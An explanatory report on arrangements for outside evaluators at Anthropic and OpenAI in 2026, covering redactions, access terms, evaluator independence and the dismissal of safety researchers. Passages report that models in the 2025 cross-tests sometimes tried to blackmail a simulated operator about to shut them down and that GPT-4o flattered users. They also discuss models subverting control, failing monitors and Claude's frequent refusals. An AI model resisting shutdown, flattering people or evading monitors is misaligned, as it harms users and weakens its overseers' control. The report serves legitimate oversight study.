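Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's published assessment, and it used this right extensively. METR could share its broadest conclusions about risk, but it reported that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for those conclusions. METR could also say that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. The analysis of possible bottlenecks, for example, is largely missing, so readers have to take METR's word that it found none.

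Anthropic said it removed the confidential details because they "could accelerate other AI developers". The concern is reasonable, since an account of exactly how a leading developer doubled its pace would be very useful to competitors, and a safety assessment that sped up the race would defeat its own purpose. But the information is also worth a great deal of money to Anthropic, which was about to sell shares to the public, and outside readers can't tell how much each motive mattered. Still, Anthropic let METR publish the criticism of its Risk Report, and it would surely have removed that criticism if it had wanted to suppress embarrassing conclusions.

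The redacted evidence might not settle the matter even if it were public. METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's were very unsure how to put it together. There was also some disagreement within METR's team. This ambiguity makes the redactions a bigger problem, because other experts could help interpret the evidence, but nobody outside METR and Anthropic can see it.

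A smaller review from the same autumn had the opposite problem, because the reviewers lacked the embedded team's access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, judged Anthropic's case using only the internal version of the August Risk Report, in which Anthropic made that case. They call their own work relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have redacted or vetoed the review but did neither, so readers can see everything the reviewers wrote.

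Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions in the embedded assessment, but accepts them if the alternative was no assessment. He also suggests, crediting the journalist Kelsey Piper, that Congress could subpoena Anthropic and read the full version.

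## What terms keep an evaluator inside a company independent?

Anthropic removed most of METR's best evidence about the pace of Anthropic's research, but their agreement allowed METR to tell readers so. Without that term, METR would have published a report with less in it, and readers might have concluded that METR had found little. Evaluators who work inside a company rely on it for a desk, a login and permission to publish, so what everyone else learns can depend on the terms of their agreement.

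### The agreements of autumn 2026

Under an arrangement announced in October, Anthropic gives six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, the company supplies their equipment and workspace and can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, adds that Anthropic can't veto their reports. Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Its other evaluators get less access than METR and narrower rights to publish.

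OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a different job for each of the company's four assessors. METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far and look for misaligned behaviour that the company's own tests may have missed. Within that run, METR can set its own priorities and experiment on checkpoints. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will review how well OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking. Apollo Research will investigate whether models try to subvert the measures that keep them under control. Goodfire, a company that analyses what happens inside models, will help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training.

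| Term | Anthropic with METR (October) | OpenAI with its four assessors (November) |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Assessments of risk across the company | A separate task for each assessor |
| Duration | Ongoing, under Amodei's pledge | Four months for Apollo Research, six weeks for Transluce |
| Contact with staff | About fifteen interviews in METR's autumn assessment | Apollo Research can talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance |
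| Internal systems and messages | Employee-like access to internal tools | Selected models and records, but not the company's Slack messages |
| Payment | None, but free use of models | None for METR or Transluce, though OpenAI covers Transluce's computing costs |
| Redaction and delay | Anthropic can require redaction of certain sensitive findings | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay |
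| Right to publish | METR publishes its results and Anthropic has no veto | Assessors publish their own reports, but Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI only uses internally |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its staff will be able to test at least one internal-only model and read its private reasoning, but can publish results only about released models. This is a serious restriction because the prototype behind the attack on Hugging Face was an internal-only model, and Transluce could not warn the public if it found a similar tendency in another one.

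Transluce could warn OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board that will receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings. If the company's managers don't resolve a dispute about access or redactions, Transluce can also appeal to the committee, which is separate from the people it is evaluating but still part of OpenAI. If METR has the same right of appeal, it may be awkward to use, because Christiano sits on the committee and is married to one of METR's lead investigators.

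OpenAI also approves which Transluce employees can take part and decides whether to grant their requests for more access. A company has good reasons to screen visitors for security risks and conflicts of interest, but it could use the same power to keep out someone who asks difficult questions. Transluce plans to publish what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. Publishing this won't get Transluce the missing information, but it will let readers see where the gaps are.

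Goodfire's role is different, and calling it an assessor is a stretch. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve safety, though it also plans to publish some of them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks much like contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. An outside specialist who helps fix a training run may well make the model safer, but that work doesn't tell the public how safe the model is.

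### What Apollo Research can publish

Six people from Apollo Research are due to work inside OpenAI for four months. They plan to assess four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developer's control, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that a model's reasoning would reveal it. Apollo will publish one report on training and another on the remaining claims.

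The agreement has a special rule for evidence that comes from conversations. If an engineer tells an Apollo researcher that the program that monitors for misbehaviour was switched off during part of a training run, Apollo can't publish this on the engineer's word alone. Either OpenAI has to confirm the statement in a formal attestation, or Apollo has to establish the fact independently, perhaps by finding a gap in the monitoring records. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

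There is a reasonable case for this rule, because the engineer might be wrong or might be describing a problem that colleagues fixed the same day. Without some check, a remark over lunch could end up in a public report as fact. The rule also gives Apollo a reason to look for records instead of relying on what people remember.

But Apollo can look for records only where OpenAI gives it access. If it can't see the monitoring records, it can publish the engineer's remark only if OpenAI confirms it, and OpenAI can refuse. Apollo's right to report a refusal makes refusing less attractive, since several refusals on the same subject would look bad. Readers might still not learn what OpenAI had refused to confirm, so they couldn't tell a trivial disagreement from a serious one.

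The rules on contact make it harder for employees to talk to Apollo's team. NPR reported that if an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches the team, it must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. The company would therefore know about the conversation before such an employee could share an embarrassing story. OpenAI points out that assessors can ask for permission to talk to more people, but that helps only if they already know whom to ask for.

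OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't do so merely because a finding is unfavourable. However, a finding can be both confidential and unfavourable. For example, details of how a monitor failed would embarrass OpenAI and also help anyone who wanted to evade the monitor. Apollo can at least explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and how far readers can check those conclusions.

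By early December, Apollo was already using its right to describe its working conditions publicly. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* quotes Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, as saying that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Examining only that part would tell Apollo little about whether OpenAI's training encourages subversion in general, and almost nothing about how models behave in internal use. The second of the assessment's two stages could be broader, but Apollo said the limits were too narrow for a credible embedded assessment.

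Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) called OpenAI's agreement to this openness an essential part of the pilot. Apollo seems to have been right to insist on it. If the assessment is inconclusive, outsiders will know that restricted access is one possible reason, and OpenAI will find it harder to present the absence of bad findings as good news.

### What independent experts had asked for

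Two months before OpenAI's announcement, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations had signed a public letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Transluce's chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt. The letter sets five conditions:

- Evaluators are meaningfully independent. The company doesn't own or govern them or have other significant business with them, and their pay doesn't depend on what they find.
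- The company brings in several organisations with different expertise and lets them say where they disagree with each other or with its staff.
- Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms. The company can redact only to protect critical interests such as intellectual property, privacy and security, and only within a limited time.
- The company can't retaliate over unflattering findings, and evaluators have funding that will survive such findings.
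- Evaluators get the same access as the company's highly privileged employees, including candid one-on-one conversations with relevant staff.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes closest to meeting the condition on access. OpenAI's arrangement with Transluce is further from meeting it, and Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to that of an employee. Steinhardt therefore asked for one standard in September and accepted a lower one in November. He signed the letter in a personal capacity, though, and Transluce may have preferred a limited pilot to none, especially as OpenAI says it intends to follow up with a deeper assessment in early 2027.

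OpenAI does better than Anthropic on the variety of its evaluators. It has given four organisations with quite different skills access at once. At Anthropic, much depends on METR, because the other evaluators see less and can publish less. If METR misreads the evidence there, another organisation may not be able to notice.

The condition on redaction is harder to apply. The commercially sensitive details that Anthropic removed from METR's November report plausibly count as intellectual property, so the condition would permit at least some of those redactions. OpenAI's ban on publishing results about internal-only models doesn't meet the condition, because it covers a whole class of models whether or not a particular result is sensitive.

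Neither agreement clearly satisfies the condition on retaliation. Lawsuits are probably a smaller worry than being replaced. If a company dislikes a report, it can choose another evaluator next time, and the first one loses its access and some of its influence. The letter calls for funding mechanisms that would support evaluators after an unflattering report, but even an evaluator with secure funding can't evaluate a company that won't give it access again.

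Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators be present continuously, because models and internal practices change quickly, and that they publish detailed reports at least once a quarter. If continuous presence isn't feasible yet, they would accept periodic visits of flexible length, with extra visits after serious incidents. OpenAI's pilots of six weeks and four months fall short of this. A fixed visit can miss problems that arise after it ends, and everyone in the company knows when the evaluators will leave.

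They also want to reverse the usual default on access, so that evaluators would get any further information they requested unless the developer gave them a specific reason for refusing. Under Transluce's agreement, OpenAI simply decides whether to grant such requests. The difference would matter most when evaluators discover during an investigation that they need a record nobody had thought to put on the list.

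A named senior employee would be responsible for the company's response to the report. The company would publish the recommendations it meant to follow, a plan for carrying them out and regular updates. Evaluators would take serious unresolved problems to the board or a similar body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. As the practice matured, they could take the worst cases to a government agency if the company's procedures had failed.

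The published terms of both arrangements include a good deal about what evaluators can see and publish, but much less about what the company must do when evaluators find something wrong. This is the largest gap in both arrangements. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that these evaluations "may not amount to much" if the findings carry little weight in developers' decisions.

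### The dispute over OpenAI's pledge

Altman had publicly supported employee-like access in September, and many safety researchers took this as a promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the programme's scope was very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. She also objected that none of them could read the company's internal Slack messages. She argued that employees tell evaluators what they are missing, and that nobody with an ordinary job at OpenAI has to work without Slack or talk only to colleagues on an approved list.

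The objection about Slack has merit because formal documents record what a company decided but often leave out the arguments beforehand. If a safety team had warned that a monitor was unreliable and lost the argument, Slack messages might be the only record of the warning. Slack also contains gossip, personal matters and trade secrets unrelated to safety, so OpenAI could reasonably want to limit access, for example by letting evaluators search only the channels of the teams they are assessing.

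OpenAI replied that there are no standards for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen these relationships and help establish good practice. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models OpenAI's researchers use.

No binding standard exists, but the Forum had published its minimum conditions two months earlier, and METR and Transluce had already used AEF-1, a standard set of terms for outside evaluations. OpenAI could have adopted those terms or explained why they were unsuitable. The lack of a binding standard also doesn't explain why evaluators should get so much less access than employees, since OpenAI already knows what its employees can see.

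Mowshowitz is pleased that the programme exists, since nobody forced OpenAI to start it, and he considers all four organisations good choices. He accepts that it may satisfy the looser White House accord. But he is worried because OpenAI presented it as a way of meeting that accord and did not mention Altman's stronger statement. He thinks this makes it look as though the company is retreating from the September pledge.

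The follow-up with Transluce will be a fair test of whether OpenAI keeps its promise to deepen access. So far, Transluce's plan for 2027 supports OpenAI's account, but Apollo's December complaint counts against it.

### Is METR independent of Anthropic?

SE Gyges objects to METR itself, so better terms would not satisfy Gyges. Gyges thinks Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors is so misleading that it could sabotage real regulation, because the public would believe that someone was checking Anthropic when nobody with authority was.

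Gyges also argues that even a completely independent METR would be too small to keep track of everything a company like Anthropic does. METR has told the press that it has about 35 employees, only some of whom evaluate models, while Anthropic employs thousands.

The more serious charge is that METR's staff are too close to Anthropic's. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some developers' staff. Gyges thinks these disclosures understate the problem. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally have to step aside, as would one whose managers had that kind of history with the company's managers.

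Gyges's complaint extends to METR's finances. Gyges does not consider METR independent while it accepts free use of developers' models, and traces some of its money to Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker whose main funders are investors in Anthropic. Coefficient funded the organisation from which METR split off, and METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme that Coefficient had financed. Gyges suspects this money was meant for METR all along, but concedes there is no proof. Coefficient's former chief executive, Karnofsky, is married to Daniela Amodei and now works at Anthropic.

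METR is at Anthropic only with the company's permission. Unlike a bank, which can't ask its regulator to leave, Anthropic could end the arrangement if it found METR too troublesome. Everyone at METR knows this, and Gyges expects it to influence how they behave.

METR's Ajeya Cotra offers a good reply to the charge of bias in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), although she was writing for herself and not in answer to Gyges. She argues that evaluators should publish their methods and as much of their evidence as they can. Outsiders would still have to trust evaluators not to lie, but wouldn't have to trust their judgement. If an evaluator went easy on a company, other scientists could read the evidence and say that the conclusion didn't follow, so it would matter less who the evaluator's friends are.

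Cotra also doubts that the job resembles a bank inspection. Supervisors can check a bank against rules about how much cash it must hold, but there is no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and developers' claims about this are too vague to verify cleanly. She thinks outsiders should work more like scientists, forming hypotheses about the danger and looking for creative ways to test them. If that is right, an evaluator with no legal powers can still be useful, though in a more modest role than the one Amodei described.

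METR's published work also counts against the idea that its staff simply protect Anthropic. In its spring review, METR (2026) called the company's evidence on automated research inadequate. In November it wrote that the public version of a later Risk Report had understated how fast research was accelerating, and concluded that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed one of the company's own warning thresholds. Anthropic's competitors and critics could quote these findings. But METR agreed both times that the catastrophic risk was low, and someone who suspects bias will wonder whether a reviewer with no ties to Anthropic would have agreed.

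Cotra's reply is weakest when an assessment is heavily redacted, like the one METR published in November, and those are the cases where it matters most. Other scientists can't check how METR weighed evidence they can't see, so they have to trust METR's judgement, which its friendships could bias. This isn't METR's fault, but openness protects readers from a biased evaluator only as far as the company allows the evidence to be published.

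Gyges seems right about authority and partly right about size. A small team can investigate one question in depth, but it can't supervise a company. The evidence that social ties have distorted METR's findings is weak, since nobody has identified a conclusion that METR softened for a friend. Dependence on permission is better documented as a problem. The Hugging Face investigators admitted that concern about future invitations had affected their drafting, and METR would face the same pressure even if it had no friends in the industry.

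### How banks, nuclear plants and Facebook handled outsiders

Bank examiners have the legal authority that METR lacks. Charnock and colleagues cite a US statute that lets federal examiners inspect all the affairs of a national bank and question its officers under oath. The Federal Reserve had similarly broad powers when it supervised Silicon Valley Bank, but the bank still failed on 10 March 2023, a day after customers withdrew $42 billion.

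Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, published a review of the Fed's own conduct that April. He reported that the bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed, about three times the number at similar banks. Examiners had criticised its plans for finding cash in an emergency in 2021, and its board and risk management in 2022. Barr concluded that supervisors had not fully understood how vulnerable the bank was and had not done enough to make it fix the problems they did find. Staff told the reviewers that they had felt pressure to collect more evidence before acting.

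The examiners had access, expertise and the power to penalise the bank, but their warnings still failed. AI evaluators have no such power, so a developer can ignore their warnings even more easily. Barr could count 31 unresolved findings because the Federal Reserve keeps each finding open until the bank has dealt with it. Nobody publicly keeps a similar list of the weaknesses that METR has found at Anthropic and OpenAI. The follow-up reports that Charnock and colleagues propose would be a first step towards one.

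AI evaluators have one advantage over bank examiners, since METR can publish its conclusions while there is still time to act on them. Examiners' findings are confidential, so the bank's customers and investors learned about the 31 problems only after it collapsed.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses nuclear plants, has inspectors who work at the plants full time. Its regulations require a plant to give them "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees", subject to security and safety checks. The regulations also bar plant staff from warning colleagues that an inspector has arrived. Under OpenAI's rules, by contrast, evaluators may have to notify the company before talking to an employee.

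The NRC has also traditionally moved inspectors to another site after at most seven years, so that they don't become too attached to the people they inspect. METR can't easily copy this because there are only a few leading developers and few people who understand their systems well. An evaluator who leaves Anthropic will probably go next to OpenAI or to an office shared with staff from both.

The NRC's funding model would address another part of Gyges's objection. Most of its budget comes from compulsory fees on the nuclear industry. A plant can't withhold its fee because it dislikes an inspector's report, so inspectors don't have to please any one company. A compulsory fee on AI developers could pay for evaluators and computing time in the same way. At present, METR has to choose between donations, which limit how many people it can hire, and favours from the companies it evaluates.

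A regulator with legal powers won't necessarily use them. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel, although the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had inspectors at the site. The agency had considered ordering an earlier shutdown to check for a related problem, but let the plant run for several more weeks. Its inspector general later found that it did so in large part because it was concerned about the cost to the owner. A government inspector can be too considerate of a company even with rotation, a secure salary and the right to enter any room.

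The study of Facebook and Instagram in the 2020 US election resembles the AI arrangements most closely, because it was voluntary. Meta, which owns both, let outside academics study how the platforms affected users' political views. The academics took no money from Meta and had the final say over the content of their papers. Meta's employees controlled the raw data and ran analyses that the academics had specified in advance.

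The project also had an official observer, Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, who was neither a Meta employee nor one of the researchers. In a 2023 *Science* article, Wagner judged the research rigorous and trustworthy but did not think others should copy the arrangement, which he called "independence by permission". Meta had honoured the academics' freedom to publish, but it understood its own data far better than they did, and they could not ask about things they did not know existed.

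One of the project's experiments compared Facebook's usual algorithmic feed with one that showed the newest posts first, and found less material from untrustworthy sources in the usual feed. In 2024 Bagchi and colleagues reported, also in *Science*, that Meta had changed the algorithm for part of the experiment as an emergency measure around the election, which reduced the amount of such material. The result was accurate for those months but may not describe how Facebook normally works. An evaluator who tests a developer's monitoring during a six-week visit could have the same problem if the company were unusually careful in those weeks.

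The Facebook study had two features that AI evaluators mostly lack. Its researchers registered their hypotheses and methods before they saw the results, so readers could check whether they had dropped an awkward question. Wagner could also watch both sides at work and publish his own judgment of how independent the research was. Apollo, METR and Transluce report the limits on their own work, and all three hope the companies will invite them back.

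## What can safety researchers employed by a developer do, and what limits them?

Safety researchers employed by a developer have access every day, whereas the assessors who worked inside OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 had access for weeks or months, on terms the company had to approve. Employed researchers can study a model while it is still in training, ask engineers why they changed it, and use far more computing power than a university could afford.

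Tomek Korbak was a lead author of the 2025 paper that urged developers to keep models' written reasoning readable, and then joined OpenAI to work on the problem. When the reasoning of the company's Astra models became harder to monitor, he helped look for the cause, according to Korbak, Wang and Balesni's open letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (October 2026). An outsider could have measured the decline through an API, but explaining it would probably have required comparing checkpoints and knowing what had changed in training.

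Employees can also influence a release. In Anthropic's biological weapons trial, Claude Opus 4 came close enough to the company's threshold for concern that staff could not rule out the danger, so Anthropic released the model in May 2025 under stricter protections. An outside group with the same result could only have published it and hoped the company would act.

Much of this influence comes from ordinary contact with colleagues. Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety at OpenAI, coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development down, and 394 OpenAI employees later signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. Her colleague Mikita Balesni talked with OpenAI's executives and board members about a joint commitment between developers, an opportunity few outsiders could get.

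### Priorities, secrecy, shares and dismissal

Safety researchers employed by a developer can advise managers, who make the final decisions. Months before the attack on Hugging Face, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) takes this account from a letter by members of Congress, who cited The New York Times. In late October, OpenAI said that when it replayed the incident, its new monitors flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. A monitor built after an incident can be expected to perform well on that incident, but the two employees seem to have identified a problem that the company could have reduced.

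In a milder case, some of OpenAI's expert testers felt in April 2025 that an update to its GPT-4o model behaved slightly oddly. The company released it anyway because trials with users looked good, then withdrew it within days because it flattered people excessively. OpenAI later wrote that releasing it had been the wrong decision.

Confidentiality limits what employees can do when managers ignore them. A researcher may know about a dangerous result and have no right to describe it to anyone outside the company. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for very advanced AI, gave limits on what he could publish as one reason for leaving in October 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI's governance team that spring, told Fortune (2024) there was a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish research on the risks. He also said the company's communications and lobbying departments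 had a growing say in what was appropriate to publish. Every company protects its trade secrets, but a press office has other reasons for holding a paper back, and the public depends on these researchers for warnings.

Safety staff also have a financial interest in the company, because developers pay employees partly in shares or similar rights, which they earn over several years. Someone who publicly warns that the next model is too dangerous to release could reduce the value of their own shares. Shares can also make it easier to leave, since a person who has already sold theirs for a large sum can afford to resign, but this helps senior employees much more than recent hires.

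Finally, the company can dismiss its safety researchers. In California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, an employer can usually dismiss an employee at any time for any reason the law does not forbid. A dismissed researcher also loses access to the models, computing power and colleagues that were the reasons for taking the job.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

Safety researchers at one developer can act as outside testers of another developer's models. In the summer of 2025, safety staff at OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal tests on each other's released models, and both companies published their results on 27 August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. The testers worked through APIs, and each company relaxed some of the external safeguards, such as filters, that would have interfered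 with the tests. The testers had less access than they had to their own companies' models, but they brought tools and experience that few independent groups could match.

Anthropic's most serious finding was that, in simulated conversations, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing than Claude or o3 to help with clearly harmful requests, including requests about biological weapons and planning terrorist attacks. Anthropic also found that o3 was at least as well aligned as its own models in most of its tests. Every model except o3 had some tendency to flatter users. All the models, including Claude, sometimes tried to blackmail a simulated operator who was about to shut them down.

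In OpenAI's tests, the Claude models were good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting some attempts to talk them out of their safety rules. On questions designed to provoke false answers, Claude declined to answer up to 70% of the time, while OpenAI's reasoning models declined less often and made more things up. A company that looked only at its own scores might not notice whether it had chosen to accept too many refusals or too many false answers.

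The comparison was rough because Anthropic's staff knew their own models better and had developed many of their tests on them, so the tests may have missed problems peculiar to OpenAI's models. The results also came late, three weeks after OpenAI released GPT-5, which the company said had improved on flattery, false answers and misuse. OpenAI was already working on these problems, so the exercise is weak evidence that Anthropic's findings caused the improvement.

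In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a tool that automates simulated conversations of this kind, so other researchers could run similar tests without waiting for an invitation. Researchers from both companies told TechCrunch that they wanted to do more cross-testing, but commercial rivalry had already complicated it. Shortly before the results came out, Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, saying that OpenAI staff had broken its terms of service, though it said it would still allow access for safety tests.

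Competition law is another deterrent. The US Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and companies harmed by such an agreement can sue for three times their losses. In *AI & Antitrust* (2021), Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield warned that cooperation on AI safety could conflict with competition law and suggested ways to reduce the risk.

Testing a competitor's released model and publishing the results is probably among the safest forms of cooperation under antitrust law, since the companies need not discuss prices, customers or release dates. Testing each other's unreleased models is riskier, because each company learns what the other is about to sell. An agreement to delay a product is riskier still. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society had argued that price competition would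 lead to shoddy and dangerous structures, but the court refused to accept that competition itself was dangerous.

Balesni's project comes closer to that line than the cross-testing did. He was working on cross-company limits on new model designs whose reasoning nobody can monitor. Such a limit could keep a faster or cheaper product off the market, which a competition authority would notice first. The developers could reply that customers benefit from systems that can be supervised, and courts weigh the benefits of many agreements against the harm. US law also reduces the possible damages for joint research projects that companies report to the authorities in advance. But the two federal antitrust agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, so companies have less official advice on what is allowed. A cautious company lawyer can easily conclude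 that not cooperating is simpler.

### OpenAI's Superalignment team and the right to warn

In July 2023, OpenAI created the Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out within four years how people could control AI much more intelligent than themselves. The company promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then.

The team did produce research that would have been difficult to do elsewhere. In an experiment published in December 2023, it trained GPT-4 on labels produced by a much weaker model, at about the level of GPT-2. This stood in for people supervising a system more capable than they are. With an improved training method, GPT-4 did about as well as GPT-3.5 on language tasks, which was better than the weak model but below GPT-4's full ability. Outsiders could repeat the experiment with smaller models, but only OpenAI could train GPT-4 this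 way.

Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, less than a year after the promise, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that his team had struggled to get computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune that month, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused its requests and never came close to giving it the promised 20%. The Decoder wrote that the company's safety teams were increasingly losing confidence in Altman. The promise had set no yearly amount and gave nobody the power to enforce it, so the team's leaders could do little except complain or leave.

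Later that May, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. Kokotajlo had refused to sign, although he said the shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth. Altman said that he was embarrassed, that he had not known about the clause on shares, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares. That last point is only a partial defence, because a threat can keep people silent even if nobody carries it out. OpenAI then released former employees from the promise.

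On 4 June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. VentureBeat reprinted it in full. The signatories asked developers for four commitments:

- The company will not ask for promises not to criticise it over risks, or punish criticism by withholding earned pay or shares.
- Staff can report concerns anonymously to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise.
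- The company supports a culture of open criticism, as long as staff protect trade secrets.
- The company will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

Only about half of the signatories gave their names, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* objected that the signatories accused OpenAI of recklessness without giving many details. That is a fair description, but the confidentiality agreements the signatories were complaining about would also explain the lack of details.

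Morris (2024), in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*, reported in late May 2024 that Altman would lead OpenAI's new Safety and Security Committee, weeks after the old safety team had gone. This was an odd arrangement, because the committee might have to overrule him as chief executive. Altman left the committee in September, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. In October OpenAI published a policy on how staff could raise concerns. The dispute also reached Anthropic. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged in July 2024 that some severance agreements had included promises not to criticise the company, and said Anthropic would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

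The fourth commitment in the letter was the hardest to get, because it would let an employee decide that the proper channels had failed. The dispute over why OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of its Superalignment team, in April 2024 shows the difficulty. He said the official reason was that he had shared a planning document with outside researchers. He also said the company told him it was dismissing him rather than warning him because he had sent the board a memo about poor security. OpenAI said the concerns he had raised did not lead to his departure.

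### The dismissals of October 2026

Two and a half years later OpenAI had a similar dispute with three safety researchers, all of whom had worked with or for outside safety organisations. Korbak had worked at Anthropic, and was the technical contact for METR during its investigation of the attack on Hugging Face. Balesni helped found Apollo Research in 2023 and also worked on OpenAI's side of the investigation. Wang had led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute before she returned to OpenAI in 2025.

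On 12 September, Altman called employee-like access for independent evaluators "a great idea". On 29 September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed the White House accord, in which the company pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. On 1 October, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni. A week later the three published their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, and on 9 October the company defended its decision on X.

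The reasons are disputed. Korbak said that OpenAI's head of safety told him in a meeting that the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that, by Korbak's account, the company told him orally, but never in writing, that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR. He answered that talking to METR was his job. Korbak and colleagues say in their letter that OpenAI was still writing the rules for the investigation after it had begun, and that he had tried to follow them as they stood.

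Balesni said OpenAI told him it had lost trust in him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He had been talking to people at other organisations to win support for the joint commitment on readable reasoning. According to the letter, he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

Wang said that OpenAI dismissed her for opening an executive's email. The company had given her access to the executive's inbox for recruiting. When she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove her access, but it did not. The executive's messages appeared alongside her own, and when she opened a sensitive one by mistake, she told the executive within minutes.

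OpenAI said that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement reported by Chan, the company said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that it could not do its work "without a high degree of trust". A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the company had found a "pattern of misconduct" that went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluation group, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). That wording suggests that such sharing was at least part of the complaint, which fits what Korbak and Balesni say they heard. But OpenAI did not confirm to Forlini that the dismissals were related to METR.

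In mid-October, Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) gave another account, reporting that OpenAI suspected the three of leaking model designs to an outside expert through the messaging app Signal. The expert was reportedly Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, who had investigated the Hugging Face attack with METR. Constantin adds that OpenAI had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that their chats with Greenblatt were set to delete messages automatically.

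The three say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company. They also deny being the source for an article in The Information on 1 September about a technique that made OpenAI's newest models harder to monitor. They say they had no motive to leak it, because the article damaged their own attempt to negotiate limits on such designs. That is a reasonable argument about the article, but it doesn't show what was in the chats. Disappearing messages make it harder for either side to prove whether the researchers shared secrets.

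OpenAI has not said publicly which information the three mishandled, which rules they broke, or whether the damage was serious. It did not answer directly when TechCrunch asked about the policies. It may have good reasons, since describing a leaked design could spread it further, and companies often avoid discussing individual employees. OpenAI was also under pressure over secrecy that month, when the authorities arrested one of its engineers on suspicion of bugging an executive meeting room. The engineer pleaded not guilty. Still, nobody outside the company can compare the alleged offence with the punishment, and as of mid-October no outside review of either side's account had been published.

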